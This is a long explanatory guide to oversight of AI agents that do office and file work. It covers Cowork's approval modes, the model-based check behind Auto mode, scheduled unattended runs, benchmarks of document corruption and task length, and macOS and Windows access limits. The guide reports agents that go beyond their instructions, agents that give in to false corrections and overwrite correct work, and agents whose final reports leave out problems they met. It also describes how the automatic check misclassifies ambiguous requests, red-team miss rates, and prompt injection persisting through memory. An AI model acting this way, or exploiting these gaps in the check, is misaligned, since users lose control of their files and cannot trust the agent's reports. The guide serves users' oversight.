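### Cowork's Manual, Auto and Skip modes

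Cowork has three modes that control when it asks for approval. How each mode handles a connector also depends on the permission the user has set for each tool, such as the tool that sends email. Anthropic lists the combinations on its help page for new users.

| Permission for the tool | Manual | Auto | Skip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without the automatic check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
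| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless the automatic check flags the action | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |

The "Always allow" setting in the first row only saves the user a click in Manual mode, but in Auto mode it usually removes the automatic check as well. Someone who chose it months ago to get rid of a repetitive prompt may have exempted that tool from Auto's main protection without knowing it. Anyone who moves from Manual to Auto should look through their "Always allow" permissions first.

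The "Always ask" setting, which Anthropic is still introducing, works well for sending email, but it covers only the tool the user chooses it for. Claude may be able to get the same information through a different tool without asking.

Auto also applies to plugins, the browser and some of Cowork's own actions, such as fetching web pages. When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about each step. The separate prompt before permanent deletion still applies by default.

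Skip has no automatic check and, like Antigravity's Turbo setting, suits only people willing to accept whatever the agent does. Anthropic advises using Skip only if you completely trust every file, app and connector involved. The merged version of chat and Cowork sensibly reduces the permission setting to Auto and Manual.

Anthropic made Auto the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and in late October it began doing the same in most of its apps. Cowork's help page also lists the Ultra plan. Enterprise plans still start in Manual, except in the Chrome side panel, and Anthropic has promised to email their administrators before changing this. Users who last chose Manual in the merged version keep it.

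### How accurate the automatic check is

The check is itself a language model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the original version handles an action:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project folder.
2. For most other actions, the model makes a quick yes-or-no decision. This stage is deliberately suspicious and flags 8.5% of harmless actions.
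3. The model looks at each flagged action again, this time reasoning through it. This reduces the share of harmless actions that it blocks to 0.4%.
4. If the model still objects, the action doesn't run, and Claude receives the reason.

The checking model receives the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the contents of files Claude has read, which keeps most hidden instructions away from it.

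Skipping edits in step 1 makes sense for programmers, who can review them in version control, but would be riskier for office workers. Anthropic doesn't say whether Cowork's check also skips edits in connected folders. If it does, the check wouldn't catch harmful overwriting there.

In Anthropic's tests, the check caught about 83% of overeager actions, which are meant to help but go beyond what the user authorised. That figure is based on only 52 real cases, of which the check missed about nine, so the true miss rate could easily be anywhere between 10% and 30%. The 0.4% figure is more reliable because it is based on 10,000 actions, though all of them came from Anthropic employees.

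Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are overeager. At these rates, the check stops about 8 of the 10 and lets 2 through. It also stops about 4 of the 990 harmless actions, so a third of its 12 blocks are false alarms. That share depends heavily on the 10, which is an invented number. If only 1 action in 1,000 were overeager, about four in five blocks would be false alarms. The check may also catch overeager actions and stop harmless ones at different rates in Cowork, where people work with receipts and letters more often than with code.

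When the check fails, it has usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user approved. In Anthropic's example, a programmer says "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the check treats this as permission to overwrite the project's history. "Clean up my Downloads folder" is similarly ambiguous, so the check is probably weakest on the kind of request a hurried user types.

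Newer results are better. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that the check had allowed. Both missed the remaining 110. In attacks by the safety firm Apollo Research using synthetic examples, the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, partly against attacks that Apollo had shared. Yan mentions a less favourable outside test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some dangerous actions when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

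Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions in Manual mode and 2.4% of those in Auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used Manual for riskier work.

### The arguments over fewer prompts

The best argument for fewer prompts is that people who get too many eventually turn them all off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands. An automatic check that misses 17% of overeager actions is much safer than no check, and in the experiment its performance stayed the same however long the session lasted.

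Prompts are also hard to answer well, even for users who haven't given up, and few people can do it in a short gap between meetings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that someone who approves an agent's actions has to judge each one as an expert would while keeping track of the plan and everything the agent has already done.

Some people do read their prompts, though, and Anthropic calls Auto "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. The model has to infer what the user wanted, which the user already knows. If the model wrongly allows an action, the user gets no prompt and loses a chance to object.

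It can also be hard to see what such a check is doing. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, compared them with five commercial agents, and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agents run longer without stopping, and it designed or commissioned most of the favourable tests. The difference between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but an independent test with office workers would be more useful than another test with programmers.

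Most people who don't program seem better off with fewer prompts, as long as the remaining ones are about things they understand. A reasonable setup is Auto for routine work and "Always ask" for the few tools that send messages or spend money. Anthropic recommends switching to Manual for sensitive files, unfamiliar tools and tasks where mistakes would be hard to undo. That is good advice, but Manual only helps if the user reads the requests.

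### Approving commands, plans or final changes

Approving commands is only one way to supervise an agent. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers also set limits in advance, work out a plan with the agent, watch it as it runs and review the results afterwards.

Even when users can see the exact command the computer will run, they often can't tell what it will do to their files. Zhong and colleagues cite `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. For the Downloads folder, the user might have to approve a script that renames 600 files, and reading it properly could take longer than some people would spend on the whole job.

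Plans are much easier to read than permission prompts. A user who sees "Create a folder for each year, rename the receipts by date and shop, and leave everything else alone" can correct it before the agent moves any files. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that they read the plans. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

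The agent may also depart from the plan. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported agents that did more than they were asked to do, without exceeding their permissions. Someone who approves a good plan still has to check whether the agent followed it.

A list of the final changes, like the one in YoloFS, can show this. For file work, that list is the most useful thing to review, as long as the user can still reject or reverse the changes.

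People also miss mistakes in finished work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology company an agent that shows its plan, its actions and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong result, although the participants could inspect every step.

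The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. These studies are very small, but they suggest that a clear account of the work can make a wrong result more convincing.

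Comparing the result with something the agent didn't write is safer. The developers Dhanorkar studied used software tests as a shortcut for this, although a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. For the expense sheet, the user could open 5 of the 40 receipts and compare their dates and amounts with the table. This takes a few minutes and would probably reveal a mistake that affects the whole sheet, such as swapped days and months. If only one total is wrong, the check has a one-in-eight chance of finding it, so anyone who needs every figure to be right has to check all 40 receipts.

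## Scheduled tasks and runs that last for hours

Comparing 5 receipts with an expense sheet takes a few minutes, but somebody has to be there to do it. An unattended run is a task that proceeds while nobody watches, whether the user started it by hand or scheduled it. Cowork makes these runs easy to set up, and Anthropic promotes it partly by promising that users can step away and come back to finished work.

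The user describes a scheduled task once and chooses how often it runs. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* lists hourly, daily, weekday and weekly runs, and tasks that start only on demand. Cowork saves the description and starts a new session with it each time. A user who liked the expense sheet might type, "Every Friday at 5 pm, add the new receipts in Downloads to the expense sheet," and then forget about it.

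When Anthropic first offered scheduled tasks, they ran only while the computer was awake and the app was open, as TechRadar's *Good new for forgetful workers* reported. Most now run in the cloud and start on time even if the laptop is closed, but they work with connectors and files saved to the user's Claude account. If the user picks a folder on the computer, Cowork turns on the "Require this computer" setting, and the task runs only while the computer is awake and the desktop app is open. The Friday expense sheet needs this setting because the receipts are in Downloads.

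A task scheduled for 5 pm on Friday can't start if the laptop is closed then. Anthropic's instructions for Cowork don't say what happens to the missed run. The desktop version of Claude Code makes up for missed runs with a single run when the computer wakes, so a task scheduled for 9 am might run at 11 pm. If a daily task misses six days, it still runs only once, and a prompt that says "add today's receipts" will leave out the receipts from the other days. "Add every receipt that isn't in the sheet yet" is safer wording in either product.

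Closing the laptop partway through a job can also leave a folder half sorted, for example if Claude loses access to the computer after moving 300 of 600 files.

For bigger jobs, Claude may act as the main agent and give parts of the task to several sub-agents, which work at the same time. One might read January's receipts while another reads February's. This saves time, but four agents are much harder to follow than one.

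### When nobody answers a prompt

If an approval prompt appears while the user is away, what happens next depends on the kind of prompt. If the user has set a connector tool to "Always ask", the task may wait for an answer or finish without the tool. Waiting is usually better, because a weekly report that should include figures from the user's email may look complete even if Claude never opened the inbox. The task's instructions should therefore include a request for a list of anything Claude couldn't reach.

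Anthropic lets users avoid these delays by setting the task to Manual and choosing "Allow for all scheduled runs" when Claude asks for permission to use a tool. This is fine for a tool that reads a calendar, but with a tool that sends email, the user approves the messages from all later runs after seeing only one.

Auto mode can also stall, because after repeatedly blocking actions it goes back to asking about each step. Files should stay in place until somebody selects "Allow" at the prompt before permanent deletion, although Anthropic doesn't describe how that prompt works in a scheduled run.

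Users who find that a scheduled task has stalled may be tempted to switch it to Skip. Each scheduled task has its own approval mode, so Skip would apply to every later run until the user changed it. Anthropic doesn't ask users to choose a mode for scheduled cloud tasks in Claude Code, so it is more important to limit what those tasks can reach.

### What not to schedule

Anthropic advises against scheduling tasks that open sensitive files, send messages, make purchases or do anything else that is hard to undo. It suggests that users start with low-risk jobs such as summaries, check the results after each run, and pause tasks that are no longer useful. It also blocks scheduled tasks from using accounts linked to Claude's Personal Finance feature.

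This is good advice, but some of Anthropic's examples don't fit it very well. One common use it lists for scheduled tasks is to periodically "sort, clean up, or process files in a designated folder". "Clean up" is ambiguous enough to make even a single request risky, and here Claude would act on it every week with nobody watching. Another example is a summary of the user's email every morning, which has Claude read messages from strangers.

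The safest file tasks to schedule read the original files without changing them and save the results in a new file. The Friday expense sheet nearly fits this pattern, as long as each run saves a new sheet with the date in its name instead of overwriting last week's.

Checking every run is also unrealistic when runs are frequent. An hourly task runs 168 times a week, and very few people will look at that many results. Users should probably base the schedule on how often they are willing to check, even if the agent could work more often.

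### How one mistake spreads

Suppose a British company asks an agent to file 2,000 receipts by month. Many show dates like 03/04/2026, which means 3 April in Britain and March 4 in the United States. Early in the run, the agent decides that the month comes first.

The agent writes a script that uses this rule and puts the April receipt in the March folder. It then adds up the receipts in each folder and reports in a summary that spending rose in March. The summary looks reasonable because every step after the first is correct, given the step before it.

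A date such as 25/04/2026 should expose the mistake, because there is no month 25. A strict script would stop with an error. A more flexible script would read that date correctly and swap the day and month only in ambiguous dates. This is worse, because some receipts would be in the right folder, making the pattern harder to spot.

Using sub-agents can hide a mistake by the main agent. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a user asked GPT-5 for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez. The main agent told a sub-agent to find the release year of a song with the same title, and the sub-agent answered 2015, the correct year for the song but not the book. Similarly, if the main agent told four sub-agents that dates start with the month, they would agree with one another even if the main agent was wrong.

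An agent can also check its own work and miss an error. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests how agents respond to false claims that correct work is wrong. In one scenario, a finance employee claims that an approved exchange rate has moved from 0.92 to 0.88. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the change to a sub-agent, which wrote 0.88 into the file and then confirmed that it was there, but the approved rate was still 0.92. In about 35% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, the agent admitted to a mistake it hadn't made and damaged correct work.

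Some long runs stop too early or go beyond the task. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collects accounts from users, including one who told an agent not to touch other files, had it repeat the rule, and still had to reverse half of its changes by hand. Another had to keep rerunning a large job and tracking what was left because the agent had stopped with parts half finished. These are anecdotes about programming work, so they can't show how common such failures are.

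An agent's final report may not mention problems it met during the run. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested coding agents with an instruction file that pointed to an outdated location. The agents usually recovered within a few steps. In one case, Anthropic's Haiku model often noted the problem while working, yet only one final report mentioned it. The omission was fairly harmless because the agents still did the job they were given. It would matter more if an agent had skipped 12 unreadable receipts.

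In a cloud session, Anthropic saves the files that Claude delivers but not the working files it used along the way. Anyone who may need to trace a mistake later can ask Claude to deliver a list of every change it made, file it skipped and assumption it relied on.

The biggest difference from a supervised run is how long a mistake can go unnoticed. Davidov recovered his wife's photographs because he learned of the loss well within iCloud's 30-day limit. If a scheduled run had deleted them on 1 March and he had first opened the folder on 5 April, iCloud's copy would have been gone. It therefore makes sense to check a folder at intervals shorter than its shortest recovery period, and at least weekly if its only protection is a 30-day recovery period.

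### What METR's time horizons measure

AI agents fail more often on longer tasks. The best-known figures on this are in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives the models more than a hundred software tasks and measures each task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

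METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, but its 80% horizon at only 3 hours 6 minutes. Reducing the failure rate from one in two to one in five therefore requires tasks at most a fifth as long. One failure in five is still far too many for a company's accounts, and the horizon for 99% success would be even shorter.

These figures measure how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can safely work alone. An agent may finish a three-hour task in minutes. The figures also count only whether the model completed the task, so an agent that gives up without doing any damage and one that deletes everything in the folder are both recorded as failures.

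The gap between the two horizons may be somewhat exaggerated. METR (2026) said in March that uncertainty about how long people need for each task probably makes the strongest models' 50% horizons too high and their 80% horizons too low. One correction would lower the 50% figures by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that advancing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than advancing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

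METR's 20 November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models remain weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. This matters for office files because there is often no automatic test of whether a letter belongs under "Insurance" or "Medical".

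Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed without help 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March, the figures were 23% and 13%. The tasks and models differ from METR's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but OpenAI's agents finished slightly less than half of even the two-to-four-hour tasks, which are much shorter than 16 hours.

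The commentator Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overestimate the length of tasks that agents can handle in practice. OpenAI's data support this claim, but also show that success rates are rising quickly.

An agent's success depends at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds figures of 69% for communication tasks and 58% for analysis, and notes that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. A good email summary is therefore weak evidence that the same agent can reorganise a set of accounts.

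### Documents damaged by repeated editing

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research experiment that is closer to office work. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, tests whether models can edit documents repeatedly without damaging them. The benchmark covers 52 fields, from accounting and recipes to music notation, and uses real text documents, most a few thousand words long.

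The method relies on edits that the model can reverse. One document is the expense ledger of a non-profit organisation. In a new session each time, the model does the following:

1. It splits the ledger into separate files by category of expense.
2. It merges those files back into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original ledger.
4. The model starts the next pair of edits from its own result, including any mistakes.

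A perfect model would return the original ledger every time. The researchers repeated this for 10 pairs of edits (20 edits) with 19 models. The table shows how closely the documents matched the originals for the three best models and one older model.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one severe error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
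| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The researchers summarise this as the three best models corrupting an average of 25% of document content. The 25% is a fall in a similarity score that gives some parts of a document more weight than others. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 can lower the score a lot, while rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower it at all. This seems right, since a user would care much more about the first change.

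Opus 4.6 lost about 27 points over 20 edits, in sudden drops rather than gradually. The models made few errors in most pairs of edits, then lost 10 points or more in a single pair. These severe errors caused about 80% of the total damage. The best models tended to introduce errors into content, while weaker models more often deleted it. Wrong content is harder to notice than missing content because the document still has the expected length and layout.

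Longer documents were damaged more. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on the shortest documents and 59.9% on documents ten times as long. Removing unrelated files raised its score on the standard test from 71.5% to 77.8%, which is another reason to connect a folder that contains only the files needed for the task.

When given tools for reading files, writing files and running code, the four models in this test scored 6 points lower on average, and GPT 5.4 dropped to 68.3%. However, Laban and colleagues used a basic set of tools and left out tasks that a short program can do, such as sorting a spreadsheet. Their result is therefore weak evidence about moving 600 files with a script, which doesn't change the files' contents.

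The study is from April 2026, and newer models probably do better, since GPT models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months. But the study's design is quite similar to a scheduled task, because each edit starts in a new session from the previous result. A user can avoid much of the accumulation of errors by having every run start from the original documents.

DELEGATE-52 uses only plain text, while offices mostly use formatted documents. *DocOps* (2026) tested agents on formatted documents and found that the agents often lost track of hidden sheets or the order of slides, or damaged formulas while making a small edit. The most common problem was that agents accepted output that looked right without checking whether it worked. For example, a spreadsheet total can look correct after an agent replaces its formula with a fixed number. To check, the user can change one expense and see whether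 the total changes.

### Checking 2,000 changed files

If an agent changes 2,000 files overnight and 10 of them are wrong, a user who opens 50 at random has only about a 22% chance of finding an error. The sample covers 2.5% of the files, so each wrong file has a 97.5% chance of being missed. The chance of missing all 10 is about 0.975^10, or 78%.

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the user would have to open roughly 520 files. At 30 seconds each, that takes more than four hours, compared with 25 minutes for the 50.

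A small sample is much better at catching a widespread mistake. If the agent had misread dates and put 200 of the 2,000 receipts in the wrong month, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Checking a small sample is therefore worthwhile, but finding no errors mainly rules out mistakes that affect a large share of the files. Even if all 50 files are correct, 100 of the rest could easily be wrong.

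Automatic checks can cover all 2,000 files, although each detects only certain errors.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File count | Missing files, including any that another file replaced | Wrong contents, names or folders, and a missing file if the agent also created a new one |
| Checksums | Any change to a file's contents | Wrong names or folders |
| Totals | Missing or incorrect amounts | Wrong dates or categories, and errors that cancel out |

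A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. If a single letter changes, the code almost certainly changes too. When a job should only move and rename files, the checksums from before and after the job should match. In a folder of 2,000 files, a full match shows that every file still has its original contents, which a person could not confirm by opening 50 of them. When a job is meant to change some of the files, checksums can show that it left the others alone.

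Calculating checksums takes a small program, which many users would have to ask the agent to run. They should do this before the job starts and keep the list of checksums where the agent can't change it. A file count is easier to get, because Finder on a Mac and File Explorer on Windows both show it.

Totals are most useful for the expense sheet, if the user compares them with a bank statement. If the sheet's total is £4,310 and the statement's is £4,370, there is a £60 error somewhere. Overall totals would match even if the agent had filed every April receipt under March, but comparing monthly totals would reveal that mistake.

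### Instructions and memory that carry mistakes forward

Each scheduled run is a new session, but it may start with information from earlier sessions or chats. When a user selects a local folder, Cowork can add folder instructions, which tell Claude about the work in that folder. Claude can also update these instructions on its own during a session. Cloud sessions start with what Claude remembers from the user's chats, and information from a task carries over to later chats. Local sessions don't use this memory.

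This helps when Claude notes something correct, such as that the company's financial year starts in April, because the user doesn't have to explain it every Friday. But if Claude wrongly notes that the month comes first in the company's dates, every later run will start with that mistake. The user might correct the expense sheet several times without realising that the instructions are the cause.

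Agents may not fix outdated instructions unless asked. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, no agent edited the outdated file or suggested correcting it. The researchers hadn't asked them to, but most people who schedule an expense sheet wouldn't ask either. The outdated location caused a visible problem because the agents looked for something that wasn't there, whereas a wrong rule about dates causes no error message.

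A prompt injection could persist in the same way. If Claude copies a hidden instruction from a stranger's PDF into the folder instructions or its memory, the instruction could affect later runs even after the user deletes the PDF. It might also be harder to recognise as an attack because it would be among Claude's own notes. Anthropic scans untrusted content, which makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

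Users can turn memory off for a single task, but only before they send the first message. Important rules for a scheduled task are safer in the task's own description, which the user can read and edit on the "Scheduled" page. When a run produces a wrong result, the user should correct the file, read the folder instructions, and remove from them any rule they didn't write and can't explain.

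## Access limits set by other products, operating systems and employers

Someone who connects one folder to Cowork relies mainly on Anthropic's software to keep the agent out of the rest of the computer. The operating system can also enforce its own limit on any company's agent, and an employer can make some of the choices for the user. In autumn 2026, Apple decided that users were giving up the Mac's limit too easily.

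Mac users can grant an app Full Disk Access, which lets it open almost every file on the computer. Apple created this permission for backup programs, which have to copy everything. In early October, Apple warned developers that some of them were using it in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history "without users' full knowledge and understanding". No Film School's *Here’s Why Apple is Issuing a Warning* reproduces the whole notice, in which Apple also says that the risks will grow substantially as AI agents become more capable and autonomous.

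Companies that make agents have a reason to ask for Full Disk Access, because an agent that can reach more files can do more kinds of work. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* names OpenClaw, Dots and Meta's Muse as agents that often encourage users to grant it. Apple's warning doesn't seem to have ended the practice. Two months later, *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's Full Disk Access* (Bonnett, 2026) described more and more agent tools requesting it.

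### One folder or the whole disk

Since version 10.15 of macOS, the Mac's operating system, Macs have normally restricted apps folder by folder. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025), the protected places include the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders and removable disks, and the rules apply to command tools as well as apps. Covering command tools is an advantage over Antigravity's folder rule, which probably didn't apply to commands.

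If a user gives an agent's app access only to Downloads, macOS still blocks it from opening Documents. With Full Disk Access, the app can also reach messages, emails, photos, videos and data from other user accounts. Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access* warns that the app can read, change, delete and export all of this without asking.

Apple's list of what the permission allows includes viewing hidden and recently deleted photos and "Browse As You on Websites". The second entry is probably there because browsers store small files that keep people logged in, and a program with access to those files can pass for the user. A permission that seems to cover only files may therefore also give a program access to the user's online accounts.

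Full Disk Access also covers Time Machine backups (Shivam, 2026, *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*). This is a good reason to refuse it even if the user has nothing private on the Mac, because it would give the agent access to both the originals and the backup.

The permission can't override ordinary file permissions, which control what each account on the computer may open. This limit does little to protect people's own files, because their accounts can open nearly all of them. It might protect another family member's files on a shared Mac, but it would be unwise to count on this, since Apple explicitly mentions data from other accounts.

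On a Mac, the system's permissions and the connected folder separately limit what Cowork can access. macOS controls which files Anthropic's desktop app can open, and the app controls which of those files Claude can open. If the app's check failed, macOS would still block any protected folder, such as Documents, that the user had never allowed the app to use. Once the app has Full Disk Access, only its own check keeps Claude out of Documents. A user who only wants Downloads sorted has no good reason to grant Full Disk Access.

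People often grant Full Disk Access for convenience, without thinking about it. The Eclectic Light Company says that when an app has trouble reaching a folder, adding it to the Full Disk Access list is usually the simplest thing to try first. It warns that this can leave many apps with access they don't need, and advises checking the list periodically.

### The dispute over Muse

In September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine, noticed that Muse's Mac app could access his messages, although he thought he had refused permission. Meta replied that if his messages had synced, he must have opted in. According to Shivam, Meta says Muse can read messages only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector.

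Both accounts could be true. Aten may have turned on both settings during setup without realising what they did together. Meta's reply is about which settings were on and doesn't address Apple's warning that people may not understand them. Similarly, in the Antigravity case, Tassos had turned on Turbo but says he never knowingly gave the agent access to the whole drive.

macOS keeps Muse out of the messages until the user grants Full Disk Access. After that, the user has to trust Meta's app to respect its own connector setting.

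Apple published its notice only days after the controversy but didn't mention Muse in it. Apple did point out that when an app reads someone's messages, it also reads what other people wrote to them, and those people never saw a permission request. No setting on Aten's Mac could solve that problem.

Some users avoid the problem by running agents on a separate computer. Engadget reports that this has contributed to shortages of the Mac mini, Apple's small desktop computer. A separate computer is a strong protection as long as the user doesn't copy all their personal files onto it or log in to all their accounts there, but it is expensive if the user only wants an agent to sort a folder.

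### What macOS 27.3 changes

Apple added the controls it had promised to a test version of macOS 27.3 on 16 November. International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* reported that Apple was expected to release the finished version in December and that details could still change. Based on Apple's instructions and Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, giving an agent access in the test version works like this:

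1. The user opens the Full Disk Access list in the Mac's settings, clicks the plus button and finds the app.
2. macOS offers to limit the app to certain folders. This is the default choice.
3. A user who wants to give the app everything has to click "Bypass System Protections" instead.
4. The user then confirms each kind of access separately, such as reading, changing, deleting and exporting all data.
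5. Only after that can the user turn on Full Disk Access, enter a password and confirm the change.

Backup programs, screen readers and some other apps get a simpler choice between allowing and refusing access.

Apple also warns on the new screen that the Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the app, according to Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*. This prompt is much better than most of the agents' own because it appears rarely, describes consequences instead of commands, and makes the safe answer the easiest one. Fatigue should matter less than in a session with 50 approval prompts, although some people will click through anyway. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, expects experienced users to do so happily.

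Tsai, who develops Mac software, objects that the folder option has no read-only setting. An app that only needs to read 40 receipts can therefore also change them. macOS also has no equivalent of Cowork's mount mode that prevents deletion, so choosing a folder would not have protected the photographs Davidov's wife kept on her desktop.

Apps also can't specify to macOS which folders they need or check which ones the user has allowed. The user has to read the app's instructions to learn which folders it needs, then select them by hand. Apple advises anyone who is unsure to contact the app's developer and wait for an answer before giving access. This advice is safe, but many people would rather click the button that makes everything work. Kevin Grant, whom Tsai quotes, doubts that users will understand what their choices mean.

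The biggest gap for current users is that the changes apply only to new requests, so an agent that received Full Disk Access in the spring keeps it. To limit that agent, the user has to remove it from the list, add it again and choose folders. The list itself may not be reliable, because Tsai still hears from customers who add an app and don't see it there.

Viticci has some sympathy for the argument that it suits Apple to discourage people from giving other companies' agents full access. Apple's own Siri AI has comparable capabilities but doesn't go through the same permission steps or appear in the list, so someone who checks the list won't see every AI system with broad access to the Mac. It is reasonable to complain that this is unfair, but the unfairness doesn't make Full Disk Access any safer.

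### Permission to control other apps

Apple is changing a second permission that matters for computer use. In macOS 27.2, one setting let an app control other apps, monitor the keyboard and record the screen. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports that version 27.3 divides that setting into Accessibility, for tools that help people with disabilities, and System & App Protection Override, for apps that automate other apps.

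With the new override setting, the user can choose which apps an agent may control and whether it must ask first for each one. For example, they could allow Mail but not Messages. If the user bypasses these limits, the agent can control the whole Mac, see every window and record every keystroke.

This gives Mac users a limit on computer use that doesn't depend on the company that made the agent. But as with Cowork's own list of approved apps, the user has to think about which files each app can reach.

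An indicator in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another. Help Net Security reports that some early testers found it annoying and complained on Reddit that they couldn't dismiss it, though Viticci mentions a Terminal command that apparently turns it off. For people who don't use the Terminal, a warning that is hard to remove is probably useful, because it shows that an agent is at work even when its window is hidden.

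### Windows and other products

Windows has an "Experimental agentic features" setting under "AI components" in its system settings. Komando (2026), in *AI apps want the keys to your computer*, reports that it is off by default. When it is on, AI agents can work in the Documents, Desktop, Downloads and Pictures folders.

Leaving the setting off by default is sensible because many people keep nearly everything they would hate to lose in those four folders, even though the folders cover much less than the whole disk. An agent asked to sort Downloads needs access to only one of them.

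The Windows setting for agentic features probably doesn't affect an agent that runs as an ordinary program with all the rights of the user's account, as Antigravity did. A user who leaves the setting off may therefore still have an agent with far wider access.

An operating system can limit an AI agent by running it under a separate account. A command to delete the user's photographs then fails unless that account has permission to delete them. However, someone has to give the account access to each folder the agent needs.

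The table compares these limits with those of three products.

| Product or setting | Files the agent can reach | What enforces the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cowork with a connected folder | The folders the user connects | Anthropic's desktop app, plus a virtual machine for code in local sessions |
| Antigravity set to "Sandboxed" | The user's trusted folders, and others with approval | Antigravity |
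| Muse set up to read messages on a Mac | Almost everything, since it needs Full Disk Access | Meta's connector settings |
| Any Mac app limited to chosen folders | The protected folders the user chooses | macOS |
| Any Mac app with Full Disk Access | Almost everything | Ordinary file permissions |
| Windows with agentic features turned on | Documents, Desktop, Downloads and Pictures | Windows |

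ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot have agent modes too. On a Mac, users can check any agent's app by looking it up under both "Files & Folders" and "Full Disk Access". These settings show what macOS allows the app to access, whatever its maker promises. They don't show files that the agent reaches through an online service, such as Google Drive, so Komando also recommends disconnecting any services the user doesn't need.

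Komando says that AI apps should not have Full Disk Access at all, while Apple accepts it if the user is certain that the app is trustworthy and needs the access. For people who use an agent to sort files and make spreadsheets, Komando's rule is easier to follow and limits them very little, because the agent only needs access to a folder they choose. She also suggests checking the settings every month.

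None of these limits stops prompt injection from affecting the folders that the agent may open.

### What employers can control

At work, the employer makes some of these decisions. Cowork is on by default on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, except in organisations that have enabled HIPAA. An owner (an administrator of the account) can turn it off for everyone, and Enterprise owners can also limit it to particular groups, such as the finance department.

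Anthropic gives owners two settings for Auto mode. One controls whether employees can use Auto, and the other controls whether new tasks can start in it. If owners leave Auto available, employees can switch to it at any time, even if their tasks start in Manual.

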